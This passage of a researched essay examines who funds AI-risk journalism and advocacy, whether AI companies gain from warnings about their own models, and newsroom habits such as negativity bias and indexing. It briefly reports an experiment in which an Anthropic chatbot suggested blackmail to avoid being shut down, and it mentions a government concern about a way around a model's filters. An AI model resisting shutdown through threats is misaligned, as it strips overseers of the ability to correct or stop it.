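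In June 2025, Coefficient Giving also gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left publication, for journalism about "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Washington Examiner lists headlines that The Argument has published since, such as "We need to be able to sue AI companies", and mentions its favourable review of a book that predicts extinction. The grant wasn't for AI coverage, and a few headlines can't show whether the donor's views influenced coverage well beyond the grant's stated purpose or the editors already agreed with the donor about AI.

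### Paying people to make videos

For years, donors to the AI safety movement spent most of their money on research and persuading elite institutions. More recently, groups in the movement have tried to reach the wider public through people with large online followings. A *Washington Post* report, carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, describes several of these programmes.

The Frame Fellowship supports established creators for eight weeks and requires 60 percent of their posts during that time to be about AI's effects on society. The money changes the message by getting people who posted about other subjects to post about AI. One fellow used to make videos about novels, and others came from climate activism. The rule doesn't dictate what opinions they express, though. Janet Oganah, a fellow with a largely female audience, mainly discusses AI and work.

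ControlAI, a British campaign group, pays creators for individual videos. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media scheme, and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

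A sponsored creator may not agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, the *SciShow* host who made the paid episode, said he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He wanted his viewers to hear various opinions, and has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI companies' hype.

A large audience doesn't always require a sponsor, either. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. The video did badly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

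These programmes mostly produce social media posts, not news reports, but they could still affect the news by making a subject popular enough for editors to notice. Paid videos also differ from Tarbell's fellowships because a campaign group openly wants viewers to support its cause, whereas a newspaper tells its readers that its own editors decide what is news.

### Money on the other side

The best-funded campaign against AI restrictions is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Technology investors and AI firms put more than $100 million into it early on, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. The committee says it faces a "vast force" that wants to slow the use of AI. Super PACs of this kind have called members of the AI safety movement "doomers"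 who hold back American progress.

The super PAC Leading the Future pays for Build American AI, an advocacy group. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI is a funder. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, texted a reporter that his project had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say" but deal directly with the people who run the super PAC. A spokesperson for Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever given money to it or any affiliated group. The newsletter Obsolete quotes a similar denial from OpenAI, which says it has no corporate affiliation with either organisation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did donate, but the company says he did so in a personal capacity.

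Transformer belongs to Tarbell, so its reporting calls for caution because one side is funding an investigation of the other. But Leamer's messages are quoted directly, and they are hard to reconcile with the denials. He may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's. If so, the dispute is partly about whether a company president's donation is ever purely personal.

AI companies also support journalism itself. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million to the AI fellowships of the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Half is in cash and half in credits for OpenAI's products, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). OpenAI is the only funder of this round. Within about a week, an AI company and a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement had each announced $10 million for journalism. If the nonprofit's gift raises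 the worry that it will slant the news, so does OpenAI's, especially since the credits encourage newsrooms to use its products.

### How large are these sums?

The amounts below are not for the same things or the same periods, but they give a rough idea of scale.

| Who pays | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | online creators | $1.2 million a year, if it follows its plan |
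| Tarbell | grants to newsrooms | at least $10 million by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | latest gift to Lenfest fellowships | $10 million, half in credits |
| Backers of Leading the Future | election campaigns | more than $100 million |
| OpenAI | the talk show TBPN | reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions" |
| OpenAI | articles from News Corp | reportedly over $250 million in five years |

Leading the Future's early total was nearly four times Tarbell's recorded income since 2022. The German publisher Axel Springer agreed to a licensing deal that pays it roughly $13 million a year for three years, according to The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*. Each year's payment is about half of Tarbell's income over five years.

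Tarbell's money is also small by the standards of the news business. Before its layoffs, the *Washington Post* was losing far more each year than Tarbell has received since 2022. In April 2026, CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, won $9 million for a project on state politics (Lever for Change, *The Trust in American Institutions Challenge Awards $9 Million to CalMatters*, 2026), almost as much as Tarbell has promised to all its newsrooms together.

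However, Tarbell's influence on AI coverage depends on its share of AI reporting, not of all journalism. Sixteen fellows would be a tiny share of the thousands of people who cover sport and politics, but in a newsroom with three AI reporters, one fellow is a third of the team. Extinction stories were also rare for years, so a few determined reporters could have noticeably increased their number.

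The timing doesn't suggest that they were the main cause. *TIME* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June 2023, when Tarbell was about a year old, and television bulletins and newspapers around the world covered the risk of extinction in September 2026 whether or not they had a Tarbell fellow. The money may have made some outlets more willing to cover the subject, or better at covering it. One supporter, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, recommended a $10,000 donation to the centre and wrote on Manifund that its journalists tended to have read the research and made fewer factual errors than others who interviewed him.

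### Did the money change the reporters?

If Tarbell's fellows do write more about danger than other AI reporters, the fellowship might have changed their views, or it might have gone to people who already held them. The money hasn't influenced a reporter who would have written the same stories without it.

Comparing fellows with reporters who narrowly missed a place could separate the fellowship's effect on coverage from the effect of who applies and gets chosen. In an invented example, 100 people apply for 20 places and the judges rank them. Over the next year, 60 percent of the winners' stories are about the dangers of AI, compared with 40 percent for other AI reporters at the same newspapers, a gap of 20 percentage points. The people ranked 21st to 40th have found jobs covering AI elsewhere, and 58 percent of their stories are about danger. Since the winners and runners-up have similar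 backgrounds and interests, only about two of the 20 points seem to come from the fellowship. The rest probably reflect who applies and whom the judges prefer.

The coding would need the same precautions as a study of licensing deals. Researchers would also need several years of applicants, because 16 fellows are too few to detect a small effect. Some runners-up will leave journalism, and if the most worried ones are the most likely to leave, comparing fellows with the remaining runners-up will overstate the fellowship's effect.

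Even a result of zero wouldn't settle the argument, because donors can change news coverage without changing anyone's views. If the fellowship pays for a reporter who is already worried about AI to fill a job that would otherwise have been empty, the newspaper will probably publish more about AI risk. To measure this effect, researchers could compare newsrooms that received a fellow with similar ones that applied for one but didn't get it. They would count all the AI stories each newsroom published before and after the fellowships began, because editors might have given fellows stories that staff reporters would otherwise have written.

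Nobody appears to have done either study. Tarbell is well placed to help because it knows who applied, how the judges ranked them and which newsrooms it turned down.

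## Do AI companies gain when their own products are called dangerous?

Donors who worry about AI have an obvious reason to fund warnings, but it is less clear why a company would tell people that its own product might kill them. Some critics of the industry think such warnings help sell the product, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Others think that fear leads to rules that shut out smaller competitors. Bode makes both arguments in *Selling You The End Of The World*, but the first needs evidence about what investors and customers believe, while the second needs evidence about what lawmakers do.

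### The marketing argument

This argument began as a complaint about critics of technology. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor at Virginia Tech who studies technology and society, wrote about "criti-hype", in which critics accept a company's exaggerated claims but present them as a threat instead of a promise. On a podcast about the idea, Vice journalists admitted that they were often fond of criti-hype themselves. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary from the education policy centre NEPC, Vinsel later complained that academics who denounce the harms of technology tend to study whatever is newest and most hyped, even when hardly anyone uses it yet.

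Criticism can help a company, as it did with Facebook. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, some people blamed misleading posts on Facebook for Donald Trump's victory in 2016. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, since advertisers would want a product that can persuade anyone of anything. Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted Bernstein in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023) and applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had been telling interviewers he was a little scared of his own technology. Unlike Vinsel, who had accused critics of repeating hype, Weiss-Blatt accused a company of spreading the alarm itself.

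The argument returned after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) held that insiders who talk about extinction are in effect claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that this talk distracts people from present harms. In October, Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made a milder version of the argument. Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertising. The person who gives it may be completely honest, but anyone who believes that AI can destroy civilisation will also believe that it can do routine work such as answering emails.

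As an explanation of why companies issue warnings, the argument has four premises:

1. People who hear that AI could kill everyone conclude that it is extremely powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for AI that they think is powerful.
3. This extra money is worth more to the company than whatever the warning costs it.
4. The company gives the warning in order to get the money.

Calling the warnings a stunt requires the last premise, but Serazio's argument doesn't, because he thinks they help to sell AI "intentional or not". It's also not obvious that calling AI dangerous would help to sell it. A virus could kill a great many people and still be useless to customers, so they need some other reason to think that a dangerous AI is useful.

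Judging by their commercials, AI companies don't expect fear to attract the general public. Serazio studied more than 70 of these commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Some encourage people to use AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If companies thought warnings about extinction would sell chatbots to families, some commercials would presumably mention the risk. Such warnings might still impress investors, who are paying for what AI could become.

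### The regulatory capture argument

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

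The computer scientist Andrew Ng is more worried about harm to open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he objects to big companies that "argue that AI is dangerous to block the free distribution" of competing open-source projects. He compares them to oil companies, which he says spent years making people afraid of nuclear power. He says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely expect AI to cause human extinction, although he strongly disagrees with them.

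A hypothetical law shows how regulatory capture could work. If it required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests and audits, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent of that revenue, while a startup with revenue of $40 million would spend half. If the law also required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, an open-source developer couldn't comply however much it spent, because thousands of people would already have copies.

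This explains the warnings only if they make such rules more likely, the company expects to gain more from weaker competition than it loses by obeying the rules, and it gives the warnings for that reason. The strategy is hard to get right, since lawmakers have to become frightened enough to restrict the rivals' products but not the company's own.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a practical test of both arguments. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, including previously unknown ones. The public first heard of it when a misconfigured website accidentally exposed a draft blog post. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft predicted a wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

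In April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million of free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*).

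Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The prices below are per million tokens the model reads and per million it writes.

| Model | Anthropic's warning | Who had access | Price to read / write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | can find severe flaws in every major operating system and browser | Glasswing partners and other selected organisations | $25 / $125 |
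| Fable 5, June 2026 | equally capable, so it needs filters on hacking and biology | the general public | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | the same model as Fable 5 with some filters removed | a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | still too capable for general release | vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | $8 / $40 |

Several details fit the suspicion that the warning was marketing. It came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, with famous partners and a video that The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* calls slick. Free credits are a common way to get customers used to a product. There was also a precedent in 2019, when OpenAI said that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release. OpenAI eventually released it, and the delay mainly made people more curious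 about the company.

However, the warning about Mythos was better supported. Even the sceptical column in The Straits Times called Anthropic's evidence "unsettling". Platformer reported that security experts were alarmed, although its columnist, Casey Newton, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Anthropic also turned away most potential customers for two months by holding the model back, which would be an expensive way to advertise unless it lacked the computing power to serve them anyway.

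A job that involved reading two million tokens and writing 200,000 would have cost $75 in April and $30 in June, when Anthropic announced the lower price. An exclusive product may sell for a high price because people think it is powerful, but a new model can also be expensive to run, so the price doesn't show whether Anthropic gained from its product being called dangerous.

The same ability makes a tool that finds security flaws both dangerous and useful. According to Anthropic's page, a model good enough to modify complex software can also find and fix its weaknesses. Any honest description of Mythos would therefore have been both a warning and an advertisement. Danger and usefulness are much less closely linked in the case of extinction, because customers have no use for an AI that escapes their control.

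The case doesn't fit the regulatory capture argument well. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

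Anthropic now had to argue that the danger was small. The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable 5's filters, and the company replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could find them too, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. We don't know whether Anthropic's April warning made officials quicker to act. If it did, the warning helped bring about a restriction that Anthropic's rivals didn't face.

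### What the companies lobbied for

AI companies don't all ask for strict rules, as they would if regulatory capture were the whole industry's plan. In May 2023, OpenAI's Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. But Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reports that OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have since lobbied aggressively against state safety rules. Anthropic, by contrast, has pushed for stricter rules.

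One law they fought over was New York's RAISE Act. The version that state legislators passed required AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and banned the release of "high-risk models", according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025 that kept the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The law's main sponsor, Alex Bores, was running for Congress. Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund, spent $8 million against him. Public First, a network that supports AI regulation, spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary in June 2026.

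Public First spent more than $63 million on that November's midterm elections, and 10 of the 17 candidates it supported won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many were in safe seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* adds that both networks promote AI and get most of their money from people in technology. Meta planned to put another $65 million into two committees of its own, mainly for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

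Anthropic contributed less to this fight than many newspapers assumed. When the company gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in February, they took the money to be for election advertisements, but Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had forbidden its use in federal elections. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation.

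Direct lobbying of the federal government involves much less money. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, spent $2.15 million from July to September 2026. Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These were records for all three, but UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter.

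Anthropic's filing lists children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's includes copyright, security assessments of advanced models, and legal protection for competitors who share information. These lists don't show which side either company took. However, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that AI companies were spending more to stop tougher regulation and to shape the rules on testing models and building data centres.

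So the regulatory capture argument could apply to Anthropic but not to the industry as a whole. The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. It endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company trying to drive out startups would not want them exempted. But Anthropic also supports stricter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors, several of which release their models for free. On chip exports, its safety argument and commercial interest coincide, as Ng's theory predicts.

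### Who gains when people dismiss the danger

People who call the warnings self-serving often have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as an official. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that Nvidia wants to sell its chips in China, and that Amodei has visited Congress to support a ban on sending the most powerful ones there. Nvidia would lose customers if lawmakers accepted that AI is too dangerous for a rival power to have.

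Meta had a similar reason to resist limits on open models, because it distributed its Llama models for free. In 2023 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that AI doomism was becoming "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion". LeCun may well have believed this, just as Amodei may believe his own warnings.

President Trump benefits politically from an AI boom that has been propping up the American economy. Pigman reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million to Trump's political causes in 2025. Still, his administration has not consistently treated AI as safe. It let companies release models without prior vetting, then cut off access to Fable 5 over a security concern. In September 2026 it got six companies, including Nvidia and Meta, to promise internal controls and outside audits, an agreement Trump called "morally binding".

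Officials in both parties disagree among themselves about AI. Public First's earliest advertisements supported two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, while Amodei's ally on chip exports was Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. Leading the Future also supports candidates from both parties. A single elite with one view of AI risk would have little reason to spend more than $110 million on both sides of an election.

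Anthropic's warnings have won it little favour with those in power, whether or not that was their purpose. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk because it insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about how the armed forces could use Claude rather than about extinction, but the administration already disliked Anthropic's talk of danger.

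### Warnings before a share sale

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is the closest thing to a test of the marketing argument, because the extinction warnings got heavy news coverage while the company was preparing the sale. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts and investors about the warnings. An analyst at the ratings agency S&P said the end of civilisation didn't come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help a company, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

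Others thought the talk could backfire. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some shareholders feared the White House would take a share of the company. Mark Malek, who chooses investments for the firm Siebert, worried more about an ordinary accident, such as the faulty update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects compete. An investor thinks an AI company will be worth $1,000 billion if its technology can do most office work and $200 billion if it can't. She considers the two equally likely, so she values the company at $600 billion. After hearing an extinction warning, she decides the technology is stronger than she thought and raises the chance of success to 60 percent, which raises her valuation to $680 billion. But if the warning also leads her to expect a 20 percent chance of harsh regulation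 that would leave the company worth only $100 billion, her valuation falls to $564 billion, which is less than before the warning.

In a letter at the front of Anthropic's IPO filing, its founders told investors that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is close to the sales pitch that critics describe. But the company also warned that a serious accident with anyone's AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

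These statements are poor evidence of a marketing campaign, because companies that sell shares have to disclose their risks, and Anthropic could hardly leave out extinction after talking about it for years. But Anthropic probably went further than it needed to. The draft that Reuters saw had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business, while a document of similar length from SpaceX, which also develops AI, had about 38 pages on risks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

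Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected to charge, and they ended their first day 17 percent higher, *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports. A month of extinction headlines hadn't scared investors away, but this doesn't show that the headlines attracted them, since revenue had grown 47 percent in a single quarter and some buyers didn't want to miss out.

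Changes in investors' estimates before the sale are more informative. In early October, after the September warnings, potential buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to about $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and then to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Neither reduction was obviously connected to the risk of extinction.

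Investors may also have a sensible reason to ignore the warnings. If the fears are exaggerated, AI shares could make them rich, and if everyone dies, it won't matter what they bought. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls this reasoning both perverse and sensible. A high share price is therefore weak evidence of whether investors believe the warnings.

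Nobody seems to have measured whether extinction warnings win or lose customers. The Paypers attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to demand for its models, particularly its programming tool Claude Code, which people can judge by trying it. The evidence on how warnings affect regulation is not much better. Two-thirds of voters in the 2026 midterms told NBC's exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good, but NDTV Profit links the growing concern to data centres and cyberattacks. No published study separates the effect of companies' warnings from the effect of these other causes.

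Some of the harm falls on individuals. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes a criminal complaint alleging that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman afterwards asked the public to tone down the debate, which suggests he didn't think fear was good for business.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the truth

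A warning can be sincere, profitable and true at the same time. A smoke alarm company makes money when people worry about fires, and its owner may have started it because her own house burned down, but we can't judge from either fact how often houses burn.

A company's motive affects how much we should learn from its warning. Suppose a company would warn the public with 80 percent probability if AI were really dangerous, and with the same probability if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. Hearing the warning should then leave our opinion unchanged. Critics who prove that a company profits from fear have removed one piece of evidence for the danger, but they haven't provided any evidence against it. Likewise, proof that Nvidia profits from reassuring the public would remove a piece of evidence that AI is safe, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI is dangerous.

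A warning from someone with nothing to gain deserves more weight, but honest people can be mistaken. If a researcher is twice as likely to speak up when AI is dangerous as when it isn't, someone who thought the danger 5 percent likely should raise that to about 10 percent after hearing her. If she were ten times as likely, it should rise to about 34 percent. The weight her warning deserves therefore depends heavily on how good her judgement is, as well as on whether she owns shares.

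Companies' actions give some idea of whether they are sincere, though these are also ambiguous. In September 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model 10 days after Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words about slowing down the most advanced AI. The company said that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week that July. A cynic would say that Amodei didn't mean what he wrote, but Amodei could reply that a company that slows down alone just falls behind its competitors, which is why he wants the whole industry to slow down together. When CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* put the charge of "safety theater" to him in an earlier interview, he answered that some of the company's claims can already be checked and that others depend on the future.

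The marketing argument is weakest for warnings from outside the industry. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had no AI company to promote when they gave their warnings in the 1950s, and Nick Bostrom published his book on superintelligence the year before OpenAI existed. Weiss-Blatt replies that for some campaigners "AI panic is their product", because it brings them donations and a career. That may be true of some of them, but it isn't a way to sell AI. An AI company would probably not pay to promote the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, which said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

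## Could newsroom habits and incentives produce this coverage without anyone steering it?

Journalists would have reasons to report warnings about AI even if no company, donor or owner gained anything from them. Frightening news attracts attention, and reporters on a deadline tend to call well-known people and follow the leading newspapers. These habits explain a good deal about which warnings become headlines and how fast they spread. They explain less well why AI coverage was mostly cheerful until a few years ago, because journalists had the same habits then.

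### What makes a warning newsworthy

News values are the qualities journalists look for, often without thinking about it, when they decide what to report. They include conflict, novelty, magnitude (how many people something affects, and how badly) and the involvement of famous people or organisations. Stories with conflict or tragedy are more likely to get coverage, according to *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, an article about storytelling in science communication.

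Suppose an editor has room for one of these invented AI stories:

- A university finds that a hiring tool gives older applicants lower scores.
- An AI company releases a slightly faster chatbot.
- A researcher leaves the same company and says its products may kill everyone.

Jacob Coxon's story has a famous company, a conflict between an employee and an employer, and a threat to everyone alive. In *Prospect*, Ball found it strange that Coxon's warning caused such a panic in September 2026, since people had been saying the same thing for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, had published a book in 2025 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Coxon's resignation was a new event that reporters could write about.

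Conflict also shapes how journalists tell AI stories. Tech Policy Press examined mainstream reporting on AI and found a recurring plot of heroes and villains, with Anthropic against OpenAI, the United States against China, or humans against machines. An extinction warning is already a story of humans against machines, so a reporter hardly needs to adapt it.

### How strongly people respond to bad news

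American explanations of gloomy news tend to blame journalists' practices. Soroka, Fournier and Nir thought this couldn't easily explain why news is negative around the world. In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019), they looked for a cause in the audience's negativity bias, the tendency to attend more to bad news than to good.

Researchers tested about 1,100 people in 17 countries on six continents. Each person watched seven BBC World News reports in random order while finger sensors recorded their pulse and small changes in sweat. On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative reports, according to the University of Michigan's account of the experiment.

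Responses varied a lot around the average. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that roughly two in five participants didn't show the bias, and in some countries it wasn't statistically significant. Soroka and colleagues concluded that good news has a large audience too. Their participants couldn't choose what to watch, so the experiment measured how people react to bad news, not whether they seek it out.

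*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used data from Upworthy, a website famous for its clickbait, to study which headlines people chose to click. Upworthy's editors often wrote several headlines for one story. The site showed each visitor one of them at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Because the story stayed the same, the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the subject. They analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views.

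On average, 1.39 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word such as "wrong" or "awful" raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. Each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. The 2.3 percent is a relative increase, so one negative word raises an average click rate from 1.39 to 1.42 percent, not to 3.69 percent. Here is the same calculation for up to three words, if each has the same effect:

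| Negative words added | Click rate | Clicks per 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39% | 1,390 |
| 1 | 1.42% | 1,422 |
| 2 | 1.45% | 1,455 |
| 3 | 1.49% | 1,488 |

No editor would notice this effect in a single test. The average headline in the data had about 3,800 views and 52 clicks, so a negative word would have added roughly one click. Other differences in wording mattered far more. In one test of four headlines about marijuana, click rates ranged from 0.58 to 0.94 percent.

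The effect grows when editors keep only the winner of each test. Suppose a site always tests a gloomy headline, with three negative words, against a neutral one. Luck and other differences in wording largely decide which wins, but the gloomy headline has a small advantage and wins 55 percent of the time. After 1,000 tests, the site has published 550 gloomy headlines and 450 neutral ones, or 22 percent more gloomy ones, although three negative words attract only 7 percent more clicks.

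The tilt toward gloomy headlines gets stronger when the site chooses among more of them, just as a small difference in average height between two groups makes a big difference in how many very tall people each group has. If Upworthy had tested 12 gloomy and 12 neutral headlines for every story, and their appeal followed a bell curve, a gloomy one would have won about 59 percent of the time. Upworthy commonly required editors to propose 25 headlines and tested about four on average. Editors therefore did most of the selection before any reader had clicked, and an editor who believes that bad news attracts readers will pick the gloomy ones.

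Robertson and colleagues expected words associated with fear to raise a headline's click rate, but those words slightly lowered it. Moral language also lowered it, while words associated with sadness raised it. The result for anger was inconclusive. These findings don't show that extinction headlines attract clicks. A headline that makes AI sound disappointing or sad might do better than one that makes it sound terrifying.

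However, people may share different stories from the ones they read. Clicking is private, while sharing lets other people see what someone cares about. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that this kind of sharing gives journalists an incentive to write more negative articles. Coxon's warning first spread through reposts on X, so research on sharing is probably more relevant to it than research on clicks.

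The Upworthy results are also more than a decade old and come from a site that described itself as positive. The site's click rates fell over time, perhaps because readers got tired of the style. Still, negative words had the strongest effect in stories about government and the economy, topics that include AI regulation and job losses.

### Whose opinions count

A reporter who wants to write that AI may destroy humanity usually needs somebody else to say it. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists tend to keep the range of views in the news within the range that prominent officials express. He called this indexing.

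Bennett tested this with the *New York Times*' coverage of Nicaragua from January 1983 to October 1986. The Reagan administration wanted to fund the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and for three years a majority in the House of Representatives resisted. The news articles contained 889 opinions about the policy, and 604 came from the US government. Only 139 came from Americans outside the government, including 30 references to opinion polls, even though a solid majority of the public opposed the policy.

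In 1986 the White House campaigned fiercely against vulnerable members of the House, and the opposition there collapsed. Opponents outside the government then nearly disappeared from the *Times* too. Bennett had once challenged the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw about a similar silence on El Salvador, and Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had stopped talking about it.

Indexing could explain how extinction became a respectable subject. Once the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement about the risk, reporters could treat warnings of extinction as one side of an argument among important people. Indexing also predicts a wider debate when officials disagree, as American politicians did about AI in 2026.

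But Bennett's theory is about governments, and politicians have played a small part in AI coverage. To apply it to AI, we have to assume that reporters take their cues from companies and scientists as they once did from Congress.

### Who speaks in AI stories

The best-known British study, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), supports that assumption. It examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33 percent of the individual sources, and academics around 17 percent. Outlets often repeated companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do, and seldom mentioned that people disputed them.

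In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) examined whose interpretations of AI appear in the news. They studied 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022, drawn from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Trained coders recorded every interpretation of AI and the person who offered it.

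| Who interprets AI | Share of all interpretations | Share without journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | – |
| Business | 13.4% | 36% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 31% |
| Other experts | 6.3% | 17% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 9% |
| Everyone else | 3.0% | 8% |

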